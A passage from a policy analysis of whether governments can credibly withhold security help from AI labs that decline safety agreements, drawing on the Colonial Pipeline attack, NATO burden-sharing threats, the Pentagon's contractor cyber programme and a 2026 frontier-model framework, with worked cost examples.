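| Looser rules on fuel, trucks and ships | Drivers and other fuel suppliers | No, it went to the whole market |
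| Looser staffing rules for restarting the line by hand | Colonial and its customers | Yes, but the shortage would have lasted longer |
| Criminal investigation and recovery of the ransom | Colonial and possible future victims | In part, but the hackers might have kept the money |
| Warnings based on the attack | Other companies | No |
| Hands-on help with Colonial's computers | Colonial | Yes, but the company turned it down |

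The government could have done much of this while refusing to deal with Colonial. But the shortage would end only when the pipeline was running again, so officials helped the company as well. They relaxed the qualification and drug-testing rules for emergency workers. The Energy Department held a call with Blount and the other agencies at least once a day, and he found this single channel extremely valuable. The president's press secretary wrote in *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Restart of Colonial Pipeline* (Psaki, 2021) that the administration had offered "any assistance needed" from the start.

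The FBI and the Justice Department also recovered part of the ransom. Colonial told the FBI about the hackers' bitcoin account on 9 May, and in June the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 bitcoins, or 85% of the coins Colonial had paid. The price of bitcoin had fallen sharply by then, so the seized coins were worth about $2.3 million, only around half the value of the original payment.

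No official or member of Congress seems to have proposed withholding any of this help because Colonial had put off its reviews. Such a proposal would have been hard to defend while millions of people were worried about fuel. At least half a dozen departments and agencies were also involved in the response, so a president who wanted to make an example of the company would have had to stop all of them from helping.

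A government would have fewer ways to limit the damage from the theft of an AI model than it had during the Colonial shutdown. With waivers, trucks and tankers could replace some of the missing fuel, and the shortage ended soon after the pipeline restarted, but waiving rules would not make up for stolen model weights.

### Help that Colonial did not want

Colonial called the FBI within hours of finding the ransom note, and the FBI brought CISA into a call that afternoon. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told the Senate that he didn't think the company would have contacted CISA if the FBI hadn't brought it in. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, disputed this. The company shared technical evidence. Within four days CISA and the FBI published advice for other companies, and they later added details that could help them spot the same hackers.

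CISA also offered to work on Colonial's own systems, but Colonial, which had hired three private security firms (Mandiant, Dragos and Black Hills), declined. On 9 June Representative Jim Langevin urged Blount to let CISA in as well. Blount replied that the agency's services were better suited to smaller companies, and Langevin later said he was outraged. On 15 June Langevin asked Eric Goldstein, the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, whether the offer still stood, and Goldstein said it did.

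More than five weeks after the attack, the government was still trying to help Colonial, which had put off security reviews and twice turned down assistance. The lawmakers complained that the company had accepted too little help. The case only moderately supports the premise that officials who care about the damage to the public will keep offering help to an uncooperative company, because the offer cost them little and they had something to gain from it. Goldstein explained that when CISA works inside a victim's network, it quickly learns how the attackers operate and can warn others. An agency that refused to help an AI lab after a break-in would similarly lose a chance to learn how foreign spies were getting into labs. In the worked example, helping costs the government $0.2 billion, but the true cost could be lower, or even negative, once the value of this information is included.

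Colonial's refusal also supports the point that a government has little leverage over a company that can buy similar help elsewhere. If CISA had threatened in 2020 to withhold help after any future attack, the threat would have had little effect on Colonial. A lab that needed protection from the most capable states would lose more if the government refused to help.

The government also depended on Colonial to tell it how much help the company needed. Officials never formally classed the attack as a significant cyber incident, which surprised several lawmakers. Goldstein said the fuel shortage was plainly significant, but Colonial had told officials that a trusted private firm was handling the computer problem well. A lab that wanted to keep the government out could give the same assurance, and officials might have no way to check it.

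### From guidelines to rules

TSA responded to the attack by making some security measures compulsory. Its first directive took effect on 28 May 2021, three weeks after the ransom note. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, to name a cybersecurity coordinator available at any time, and to compare their defences with TSA's guidelines and report the gaps. TSA already had the legal power to require all of this. In 2010, Representative Christopher Carney had pressed Fox on whether pipelines needed regulation, and an industry witness at the same hearing had said that regulations "waste a lot of resources".

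Colonial agreed to the cyber review at about the time the directive took effect, and scheduled it for late July. The attack alone might have persuaded it to agree, but in mid-June it still had not agreed to a physical security review, which suggests that the attack had not made it eager to cooperate in general.

Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full House committee, argued for compulsion. He told Proctor that companies that know they don't have to comply will tell TSA to come back next month, and then in six months. He did not suggest making help conditional on compliance. That would have given Colonial another reason to cooperate, but it would have left the company's customers exposed if it still delayed.

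A second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of network design, much like the review Colonial had postponed. Pipeline companies complained that the requirements were too rigid for the equipment they used. In July 2022, TSA rewrote the directive to set the results it wanted and give companies more choice over how to achieve them. In November 2024, it proposed a permanent rule to replace the directives, which lapse unless TSA renews them.

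Senator Ron Johnson had anticipated these complaints at the June 2021 hearing, where he warned that federal standards would often be out of date and that the government would end up penalising companies for being victims of crime. He preferred private certification, with insurance rates that depended on how well a company met the standards. His concern about outdated standards would apply even more to AI labs, whose technology changes much faster than pipelines do.

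Companies could still refuse the government's help under the new rules. Goldstein told Representative Elissa Slotkin that a pipeline operator had to report an attack but could choose a private firm to deal with it. TSA could therefore require minimum security without forcing companies to accept government help or threatening to withhold it. Governments could take the same approach with AI labs, but TSA took it only after a public disaster. Carney had warned in 2010 that "there is no problem until there is a problem", and that people would then ask why nobody had regulated the industry. If a foreign state secretly stole a model's weights, the public might not ask because it might not know about the theft.

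## NATO threats to leave low-spending allies undefended

Nobody threatened to withhold help from Colonial Pipeline, but American leaders have threatened for decades to leave low-spending military allies undefended, although doing so would hurt the United States as well. By 2025 every member of NATO, an alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, was meeting a spending target that only three had met in 2014. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of the increase, but the case is still the best evidence that a government can gain from a threat it would rather not carry out.

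Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, members treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all. If Russia seized part of an ally, most of the harm to the United States would be the same whatever that ally had spent on its army. The United States could lose bases that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump*, help it project power into Africa and the Middle East, and its other allies would wonder whether it would defend them. Verstraete (2026), in a brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute, noted that the Trump administration's National Security Strategy still called Europe "strategically and culturally vital", despite its hostile language about the European Union. A threat to abandon a low-spending ally therefore has the same weakness as a threat to leave a holdout lab open to spies, which is that carrying it out would also harm the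 country making it.

### Why smaller allies spend less

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser treated defence as a public good that each country buys in its own interest. They concluded that an alliance will spend too little overall and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

Suppose $10bn of new weapons would be worth $15bn to the whole alliance, and each member benefits in proportion to the size of its economy. A member with 70% of the alliance's economy would gain $10.5bn, so it buys the weapons. A member with 10% would gain only $1.5bn, so it leaves the purchase to the larger member. If the next $10bn of weapons would be worth $12bn to the alliance, even the larger member would gain only $8.4bn, so nobody buys them, although they would be worth more to the alliance than they cost.

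*International Alliances*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Georgia, gives figures for 1964 that mostly fit the theory. The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence, France 6.7%, Italy 4.1% and Denmark 3.3%. Turkey spent 5.8% despite having a smaller economy than Denmark, but it bordered the Soviet Union and so had more use for an army of its own.

A believable threat to abandon low spenders would change how each ally decides what to spend on defense, because an ally that spent too little could no longer count on forces that others had paid for.

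### Threats and spending since 1953

In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Europeans of "an agonizing reappraisal" of American policy unless they became more self-reliant. John F. Kennedy later threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany to get compensation for the cost of stationing them. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, the success of such pressure has varied widely.

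Richard Nixon was comparatively successful at getting allies to spend more on defense in the early 1970s. Members of Congress were calling for US troops to come home, and his administration told the allies that higher spending was their best hope of preventing it. West Germany in particular spent more, according to *Achieving burden-sharing* (Blankenship, 2025). Nixon's warning was easier to believe because the pressure to withdraw came from Congress, which he did not control.

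NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2% of GDP on defence. In 2011, US defence secretary Robert Gates was still warning of "dwindling appetite and patience" in Washington. NATO leaders renewed the commitment in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. At a summit in 2018, President Trump reportedly told allies that the United States would act alone unless they raised their spending by January 2019.

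Trump went further in February 2024, while campaigning to return to office. He said an ally had asked whether he would protect it from Russia if it had not paid, and that he had replied, "No I would not protect you," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Donald Trump Says He Will Not Protect Delinquent NATO Members*. He added that he would encourage the Russians to "do whatever the hell they want".

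| Year | Allies spending at least 2% of GDP | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | Russia annexes Crimea |
| 2018 | 6 | Trump's ultimatum at the Brussels summit |
| 2023 | 11 | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the year before |
| 2024 | 23 on an early estimate, at most 21 on later figures | Trump's campaign remark |
| 2025 | All | Trump's return to office |

Fox Business' *Which NATO countries are meeting the 2% defense spending commitment?* gives the early estimate for 2024. A year later, Modern Diplomacy's *All NATO members meet 2% defence spending goal* (2025) reported that more than ten allies had in fact remained below the target.

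In June 2025 the allies met in The Hague to consider a much higher spending target. On his way there, Trump said he would not give his position on Article 5 until he arrived, according to European Pravda's *NATO declaration on Ukraine and defence spending* (2025). In NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), the leaders reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to collective defence and promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035. Of this, 3.5% is for core defence and 1.5% for related needs such as protecting infrastructure and networks.

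Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, insisted that the country could meet its military obligations by spending 2.1% of GDP. The Hague declaration attributes the promise to spend 5% to "the Allies" without further details, which allowed Spain to sign without accepting that figure for itself (González, 2025, *NATO allies commit in The Hague to investing 5% of GDP*). Trump responded by threatening Spain with worse trade terms. That threat was easier to believe than a threat to leave Spain undefended, because a tariff would not help Russia.

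By July 2026, five allies expected to reach 3.5% of GDP that year, up from three in 2025 (NATO, *Defence Investment Update*, 2026). Trump was considering penalties for those that fell short (Quarshie, *Trump eyeing penalties on NATO allies not hitting defense dues*, 2026). The United States was also planning to reduce its forces in Europe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *At the NATO Summit, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling* (2026) linked the faster withdrawal to a quarrel over support for the American and Israeli war against Iran. Allies were therefore losing some protection for reasons unrelated to their defence budgets, just as those budgets reached a record.

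### Fear of Russia and fear of abandonment

The timing suggests that Russia mattered more than Trump until 2024. Only three more countries reached 2% between 2014 and 2018, and European Security & Defence's *Enhanced Resolve* (2024) argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the ultimate catalyst. Experts whom Sherman interviewed for *Why Donald Trump's boast that he got 'delinquent' NATO allies* (2024) also credited Russia's actions. Trump's remark in February 2024 can explain little of that year's jump in spending because most governments had already set their budgets, though they could see when they did so that he might return to office.

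American pressure explains the Hague pledge better than the war in Ukraine does. Trump demanded in January 2025 that the allies spend 5% of GDP on defence, a target they had not set in three years of full-scale war. Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035* reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said they would never have agreed to the pledge without Trump's pressure. Rutte had good reason to flatter Trump, but without that pressure it is hard to explain why the pledge matched Trump's demand.

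*You don't Pay Your Bills You Get No Protection* (Founta, Kollias and Tzeremes, 2025) looks for an effect of Trump's first term using data from 2009 to 2021, before the 2022 invasion. It uses a statistical test to find the years in which each current member's average military spending as a share of GDP shifted. Fourteen countries had a shift in 2019 and another seven in 2018, around the time of Trump's ultimatum. The paper calls this tentative evidence of a Trump effect and does not claim that he caused the shifts. One of the 21 countries was Sweden, which joined NATO only in 2024 and so had no American guarantee to lose in 2019. Average spending rose only from 1.49% of GDP in the Obama years to 1.59% in 2017–2021.

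Complaints alone seem to achieve little. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared presidents' public criticism of allies with the allies' later spending, taking into account outside threats, budgets, economic growth and unemployment. They concluded that criticism was at best ineffective and might reduce spending in the long run. But a president can criticise allies without making them doubt that he would defend them.

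In a talk summarised by the research company NSI, Blankenship reported that allies tend to raise military spending when American politicians are pressing for withdrawal from abroad. He also reported that allies sharing a land border with the common enemy spend more, and that the number of American troops abroad had no clear effect on spending.

An experiment in late October 2024, when the US presidential race was too close to call, came closer to separating the two fears. Political scientists gave 2,973 people in Britain, Germany and Sweden a short description of NATO and its 2% target. They showed one randomly chosen group a map of a predicted Trump victory, along with his remark about Russia. Another group saw a map of a predicted Kamala Harris victory, along with her promise to stand by NATO, and a control group saw neither.

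Support for higher defence spending was 2.9 percentage points greater among people who read Trump's threat than among those who read Harris's promise. The gap was 5.7 points in Germany and not statistically significant in Britain or Sweden. Both groups faced the same danger from Russia that week, so they differed mainly in what they had read about the United States. However, Trump's threat also invited people to imagine a Russian attack, so the experiment may not have completely separated fear of Russia from fear of losing American protection.

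Russia's actions have also affected public opinion. Researchers surveyed a group of Italians before the 2022 invasion and again three weeks after it, and found that their support for military spending had risen. Fear of Russia probably explains most of the rise in spending up to 2024, and American pressure probably explains much of the new target. The two also reinforce each other, because losing an ally's protection matters little to a country that is unlikely to be attacked.

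### Why doubt can be enough

A threat to abandon allies can work even if they are not sure that the United States would carry it out. According to Blankenship, its effect depends on whether allies think Washington might follow through, how much harm they would suffer if they fought alone, and whether they trust Washington to protect them once they comply. He considers the harm more important than the probability. A country next to a much stronger enemy has reason to comply even if it thinks abandonment is unlikely.

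Trump has left open the possibility that the United States would not defend its NATO allies. The EU Institute for Security Studies (2025) observed that American officials often reassure Europe, while the president is sometimes deliberately ambiguous, for instance by saying that Article 5 has "numerous definitions". The institute also cites a survey in which European experts judged that an American withdrawal would be as destabilising for the EU as a Russian nuclear attack. Europe could not quickly replace what it would lose, since it lacks integrated missile defence, long-range precision weapons and transport aircraft, according to the Atlantic Council.

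In the worked example, the lab joins if it sees more than a 25% chance that the government will refuse to help. If a theft would cost the lab $100bn instead of $20bn, a 5% chance would be enough. An ally on Russia's border is more like the lab with $100bn to lose. Spain is far from Russia and would lose less if American protection became doubtful, which may be one reason it could reject the 5% spending target.

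The threat to allies is also more believable than the threat to a lab. An invaded country would lose far more than the United States, so its leaders can easily imagine an American president deciding that it is not worth a war. In the worked example, by contrast, the state loses five times as much from a theft as the lab does. Labs have some reason to think the government might withhold help anyway, because officials accepted real losses to punish a company in the government's quarrel with Anthropic. But a lab that compares its own loss with the state's will still find that hard to believe.

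NATO's record probably overstates how much a government could gain from such doubt, because the United States wanted allies to build up their own defences, which a country that fears abandonment will want to do anyway. Jimmy Carter, for example, promised in his election campaign to withdraw American ground forces from South Korea. Officials and members of Congress stopped him, but the South Koreans were worried enough to raise defence spending substantially.

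A lab that feared abandonment would likewise have a reason to hire more guards. That fear would give it a reason to accept a safety agreement's tests or limits on research only if it believed that joining would secure the government's protection. The American withdrawals of 2026 show how a government can weaken that belief. Allies had raised their spending, but the United States was still withdrawing troops from them in a dispute over Iran.

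### The costs of keeping allies in doubt

This doubt harms the United States even if it never abandons an ally. Responding to Trump's 2024 remark, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said that any suggestion that allies would not defend each other put American and European soldiers at greater risk (PBS News, *NATO secretary general says Trump puts allies at risk*, 2024). An enemy that doubts the guarantee may test it. Blankenship (2024) thinks Russia is unlikely to conquer large parts of Europe but could quickly seize a small area and leave the allies to decide whether to fight for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers Trump's use of the alliance to coerce Europe more dangerous than a full American withdrawal, which would at least have been clear.

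Allies also look for other protection. In a paper for the German Council on Foreign Relations, Logan and Tausendfreund urge Europe to build its own security system because American reliability is in doubt. In the 2024 experiment, people who read Trump's threat were 3.9 points more supportive than the control group of making defence decisions without consulting other countries. In a separate survey of foreign policy elites in 16 European NATO countries, support for acquiring nuclear weapons rose modestly in response to threats tied to spending, and rose more in response to unconditional signs of American withdrawal. As allies become less dependent, Washington has less influence over them on other matters, such as trade and sanctions.

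The threat may also lose force if it is repeated. Blankenship points out that allies may refuse a demand because they expect another to follow, and may come to see repeated threats as bluffs. NATO raised its spending target from 2% to 5% of GDP in the same year that every ally reached 2%. Europeans may also wait for a new US president. Smeltz reports in *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* that majorities in nine European countries expect relations with the United States to improve under one. A lab could also wait for a new administration.

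### How a threatened lab might respond

A lab's closest equivalent to rearming is buying private security, which could make the government's threat more credible. In the moral hazard example, a lab without state help bought $3bn of extra security, which cut its risk of theft to 12%, compared with 10% for a lab with help. If a holdout did the same after a refusal, the refusal would raise the risk by only 2 percentage points. That would cost the state $2bn on average, less than the $5.2bn it would gain by keeping its word. The lab would be $3.4bn worse off than with state help, so it would join if it thought the chance of refusal was above 29%.

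But the lab could try to keep the government's help by staying weak. If it made clear that it would not buy the extra security, refusal would again cost the state $20bn. Henry Kissinger observed a similar problem in the 1970s, when American pressure to bring troops home made allies less willing to strengthen their forces, in case this gave the Americans a reason to leave. This would be a real risk for the lab, but it could also delay its security spending without announcing why. Private security cannot replace counterintelligence against the most capable states, so even if a lab spent heavily, the government might still face a large loss.

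A lab could also move some of its researchers and data centres to another country, where a government that wanted an AI industry might offer protection and electricity on easier terms. Washington could use export controls to make this difficult, but it would then be forcing the lab to stay in a country that had refused to protect it. If the lab did move, American officials would have less control over its models, and their theft abroad could still strengthen China.

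Spies might react before the lab did. If they shifted their efforts to a leading lab that had lost its protection, they might raise its risk from 30% to, say, 50%. A 12.5% chance of refusal would then be enough to make the lab join. But refusing would cost the state $40bn on average, so the lab would have more reason to think the government was bluffing.

The government could make the threat in private to avoid advertising a target, but it would then lose most of the $5bn reputational gain that gave it a reason to carry out the threat.

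## Graded help: the Pentagon's cyber programme for contractors and the 2026 AI framework

A government can offer tiered support, giving every lab basic security help and reserving further help for labs that cooperate. A lab that refuses to cooperate would still have some protection against foreign spies, so withholding the further help would do only limited damage, and officials might actually do it. The Pentagon has graded its help to military contractors since 2012. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary programme for AI labs, and labs that join may end up with more help than their competitors.

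### The Pentagon's programme for contractors

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program is the Pentagon's voluntary scheme for helping its contractors keep out spies, who can learn about a weapon by hacking a company that makes one of its parts. Members receive reports on hackers and their methods, analysis of malicious software and advice on repairing the damage after an attack. They can also consult the Pentagon's analysts directly. The Pentagon encourages members to report suspicious activity on their networks, and its Cyber Crime Center shares the lessons without naming the company.

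When the programme began, a contractor could join only if it had a security clearance and could safeguard classified material. The Pentagon has since loosened the conditions twice. The numbers below are the Pentagon's estimates from the latest rule, *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (Federal Register, 2024).

| Year of the rule | Contractors that could join | Estimated number |
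|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Those with a clearance and the means to safeguard classified material | 2,650 |
| 2015 | All those with a clearance | 8,500, rising to 12,000 by 2022 |
| 2024 | All those whose own systems handle sensitive but unclassified defence information | Up to 80,000 |

Any member of the programme can get its unclassified reports, but a company still needs a clearance and secure equipment to receive classified ones electronically.

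The NSA offers contractors a separate set of free services. The best known one checks each internet address that a company's computers try to reach and blocks those that hackers are known to use. It makes 70 million of these checks a day, according to the NSA, which also studies the data to learn how foreign states are targeting contractors. The NSA's *DIB Services* (2024) lists three others: a survey of weak points visible to an outside attacker, automated attempts to break in, and non-public threat intelligence. To enrol, a contractor confirms that it is eligible and signs an agreement.

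### Why the Pentagon let more companies in

The Pentagon made the 2024 change partly because of demand. Applications rose from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and the share from companies that did not qualify rose from 10% to 45%. The Pentagon also said that smaller contractors have less to spend on protection, so an adversary may be able to reach important information through them. It already required as many as 80,000 contractors to report cyber incidents, but only 12,000 of them could join the programme.

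The Pentagon offered help to companies outside the programme because it concluded that they could still lose the country's secrets. Officials deciding whether to protect a lab that will not cooperate would have the same worry.

But none of the newly eligible companies had refused anything. The original conditions concerned who could be trusted with secrets, so the Pentagon gave up no bargaining power when it dropped them. The Pentagon also took 12 years to get from the first rule to the latest, and the last change took 11 months from proposal to effect. Officials seem able to tolerate a gap in protection for a long time when the losses are spread over thousands of companies, but a leading AI lab would be much harder to overlook.

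Companies outside the programme could still get some help. Congress requires the Pentagon to have a way to help contractors that are critical to military operations detect and deal with break-ins, if they ask, whether or not they have joined the programme. The law therefore already gives these contractors something like a basic tier of support. The Pentagon also refers applicants that don't qualify for the programme to other agencies.

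A company gets the upper tier's classified reports because it can keep them secret, not as a reward for good behaviour. When a commenter on the 2024 rule asked whether access might one day depend on a company's security certification, the Pentagon replied that the programme did not have companies' certification levels or scores, and that it shared as much as the classification rules allowed. The programme therefore offers little evidence on what happens when a government gives more help to companies that cooperate more.

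The Pentagon's programme suggests that companies may not value such help much. Only about 1,000 of the 12,000 eligible contractors had joined by 2024, although membership was free and the Pentagon put the cost of the paperwork at under $40. The Pentagon expected about 10% of the larger group to join over roughly a decade. Some small companies may not have heard of the programme, or may have nobody who can use the reports. Still, most contractors evidently saw little value in joining, so a threat to keep them out would have had little effect.

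The government also saves very little by turning a company away. The Pentagon estimates that running the system and analysing members' reports would cost about $9 million a year with 8,000 members, or a little over $1,100 each.

### The voluntary framework for frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for AI developers, mainly because of worries about models that are good at hacking. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director decides, with the help of classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". A lab that takes part can do three things:

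- ask whether a model it is still developing will qualify
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before the lab releases it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences

The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the framework is only partly voluntary, because labs cannot refuse the label even though they can decline to join the programme.

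The order does not reserve protection against theft for labs that take part, but lawyers have suggested that labs that stay out could get less help. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) told developers that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) made the same point more positively, saying that labs that engage early may build credibility with the security agencies. Both firms were predicting how officials would behave, and law firms tend to advise caution.

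The most likely source of those cybersecurity resources is the national security memorandum that Trump signed three days later, which directed agencies to develop partnerships with willing companies. The White House said these partnerships might include "technical support similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", so labs could get much the same services as military contractors. The memorandum does not require labs to join the testing framework first, but the NSA has a leading role in both and could easily favour labs it already works with.

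The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether the final version promises members any security help. Secret help can still attract labs that know about it, but a lab that has not seen the terms cannot tell what it would lose by refusing.

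According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which spies have no need to steal because their weights are public.

### Who takes part, and what they get

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). It was unclear whether the programme was fully running.

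VandeHei reported that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delaying them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, a lab that wants to release its models smoothly has a strong reason to cooperate, separate from any need for protection against spies.

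In a separate voluntary programme, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release (PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under President Biden, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

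In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to better internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Labs will evidently join an agreement that gives them no exclusive benefit if joining requires little of them.

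The security help that participants receive in return is much less clear. There is no public evidence that an agency has given a lab more protection for joining the framework, or less for staying out. The publicly known help has gone to everyone. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for AI-related incidents. When the NSA learned how close the labs might be to weakening encryption, it issued a public warning and then guidelines that any company could use.

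The way the administration has organised its contacts with labs may make a basic tier harder to run. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible part in it. CISA offers help to almost any company, as it did to Colonial Pipeline. The intelligence agencies are more used to working with a small group they trust, so they may be better suited to the upper tier than the basic one.

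### Which kinds of help to reserve

A government deciding which help to reserve for labs that cooperate needs to know whether withholding each kind would make theft more likely and whether a lab would miss it. The answers below are judgements about a typical frontier lab.

| Kind of help | Would withholding it raise the risk of theft? | Does the lab value it? | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
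| Warning of a live intrusion | Yes, sharply | Highly | Every lab |
| Routine threat briefings | Slightly | Somewhat; it can buy similar reports | Members, except for urgent items |
| Vetting of staff | Yes, for people who can reach the weights | Somewhat; it may slow hiring | Every lab for those people, members for the rest |
| Subsidised secure facilities | Yes, unless the lab would build them anyway | Highly | Depends on what the lab would do without the subsidy |
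| Faster clearances | Hardly, once a few security staff have them | Yes, especially for government work | Members |
| Government contracts | No | Usually highly | Members |

The easiest cases are at the top and bottom of the scale. If the NSA sees Chinese hackers inside a lab's network, it will want to tell the lab within minutes, whether or not the lab supports a safety agreement. Withholding a contract to write software for the Treasury, by contrast, would not make the lab's servers any easier to hack.

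An agency generally cannot describe a classified threat to someone without a clearance, so a lab with no cleared staff might miss even the warnings that every lab is supposed to get. The government could solve this by clearing a few security staff at every lab and giving member labs priority when clearing the rest of their staff. That priority would still be valuable to a lab that wanted to put hundreds of engineers on secret projects.

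Vetting can be divided in a similar way. The government could check the few people at every lab who have access to the weights against its records on foreign agents. It could offer the same checks on other staff only to member labs.

Contracts are a good reward partly because they are public, unlike classified briefings, so other labs would soon notice if a holdout won a large one. The market is also growing. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

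But refusing contracts is harder when the government wants the product. The NSA got exceptions to use Anthropic's Mythos, and by August it was testing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to reporting cited by Defense One. The June memorandum allows waivers for such cases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, so other labs with a unique model can hope for one.

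### What the reserved help is worth to a lab

In the worked example, government help cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. Suppose the government gives every lab the help responsible for 19 of those points and reserves only routine briefings, which account for the remaining point, for labs that cooperate.

Withholding the briefings from a holdout would cost the state 1% of $100bn, or $1bn. The state gains about $5bn by keeping its word, so the threat is credible. It would still be credible if refusing something so minor did much less for the government's reputation, as long as the gain was above $1bn. But the lab would lose only 1% of $20bn, or $0.2bn, without the briefings, and joining would cost it $1bn, so it stays out.

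The threat to refuse help is both credible and strong enough only between 5 and 5.2 points. Reserving more help of the same kind, or dividing the help into tiers, does not widen that range.

Benefits that have nothing to do with theft do widen it. If v is their value to the lab, and the other symbols are the same as before, the lab joins when

q × (x × d + v) > c

The government's own condition for refusing does not contain v, so it can raise v without making its threat less credible. (This assumes that the state loses nothing else by withholding these benefits, which is not quite true of a contract for a model it badly wants.)

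| What the government reserves | Cut in the chance of theft | State's expected loss if it refuses | Lab's loss if refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine briefings | 1 point | $1bn | $0.2bn | Credible, but the lab stays out |
| All security help | 20 points | $20bn | $4bn | Not credible |
| Contracts and faster clearances worth $1.5bn | None | $0 | $1.5bn | The lab joins |
| Briefings, plus contracts worth $0.9bn | 1 point | $1bn | $1.1bn | The lab joins |

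In the last row, the briefings account for less than a fifth of the lab's incentive to join. They can still change the lab's decision, but most of the pressure comes from contracts. A government that grades its help this way is relying mainly on its power as a customer.

Small benefits may secure small concessions. If giving the NSA a model 30 days early costs a lab only $0.1bn, perhaps because the lab would have spent those weeks testing it anyway, then briefings worth $0.2bn are enough. An agreement that limited the lab's research or delayed its best models for a year would cost far more, so briefings would not be enough, and contracts might not be either, as Anthropic's refusal showed.

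### When a briefing becomes a warning

In a crisis, the tiers are likely to be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agency learns that a Chinese group has found a way into a type of server that several labs use, but has not seen an attack on any of the labs. Under the rules, this could count as a routine briefing, which a holdout does not get, or an early warning, which it does. Officials who are worried about theft will probably call it a warning.

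This could remove most of the value of the upper tier. Suppose the briefings matter only in a crisis, which has a one in ten chance, and would then cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The average reduction is one point, as in the table. But in a crisis, withholding the briefings would cost the government $10bn, about twice what it gains by being firm, so it would provide them. A holdout that foresees this expects to lose nothing, even though the threat looked credible when the government made it.

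Late help is usually worse than early help, so a lab would still lose something by holding out. A company that has never worked with an agency may lack the cleared staff or secure equipment to receive a classified report, or may not know how to act on it. If late briefings cut the chance of theft by seven percentage points instead of 10, the holdout would be $600 million worse off in a crisis and $60 million worse off on average, which is far too little to make it join. The state would lose five times as much from the delay, which gives officials a reason to prepare the holdout in advance.

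Officials could write a clear rule in advance. It could, for example, promise every lab any information about an attack on its own systems and reserve general reports on hackers' methods for members. Such a rule would help officials refuse borderline requests in quiet times. It would help less in an emergency, because the same agencies would interpret it and could justify almost any disclosure as a warning.

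Agencies would also want to see what was happening on a holdout's network, as CISA wanted to with Colonial's. If the NSA excluded a leading lab from services like those it gives contractors, it might miss the first signs of a campaign also targeting the labs that had joined.

### Labs that can pay for their own security

The 2024 rule mentions that members of the Pentagon's programme can avoid paying private companies for threat intelligence. This benefits a small manufacturer, but a frontier lab can buy the reports itself. If equally good reports cost $50 million, exclusion from the government's briefings costs the lab $50 million instead of $200 million. The state also no longer expects a loss from refusing, so its threat to refuse becomes easier to carry out but even less useful.

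Only the government can check a lab's staff against government records on foreign agents or grant them clearances, so a lab cannot buy either. But the record checks protect the weights, so the government would want every lab to have them for its most sensitive staff. The best benefits to reserve for cooperating labs are those that a lab cannot buy and that do little to prevent theft. Clearances for government projects meet both conditions fairly well, and a faster path through the NSA's reviews of new models might too.

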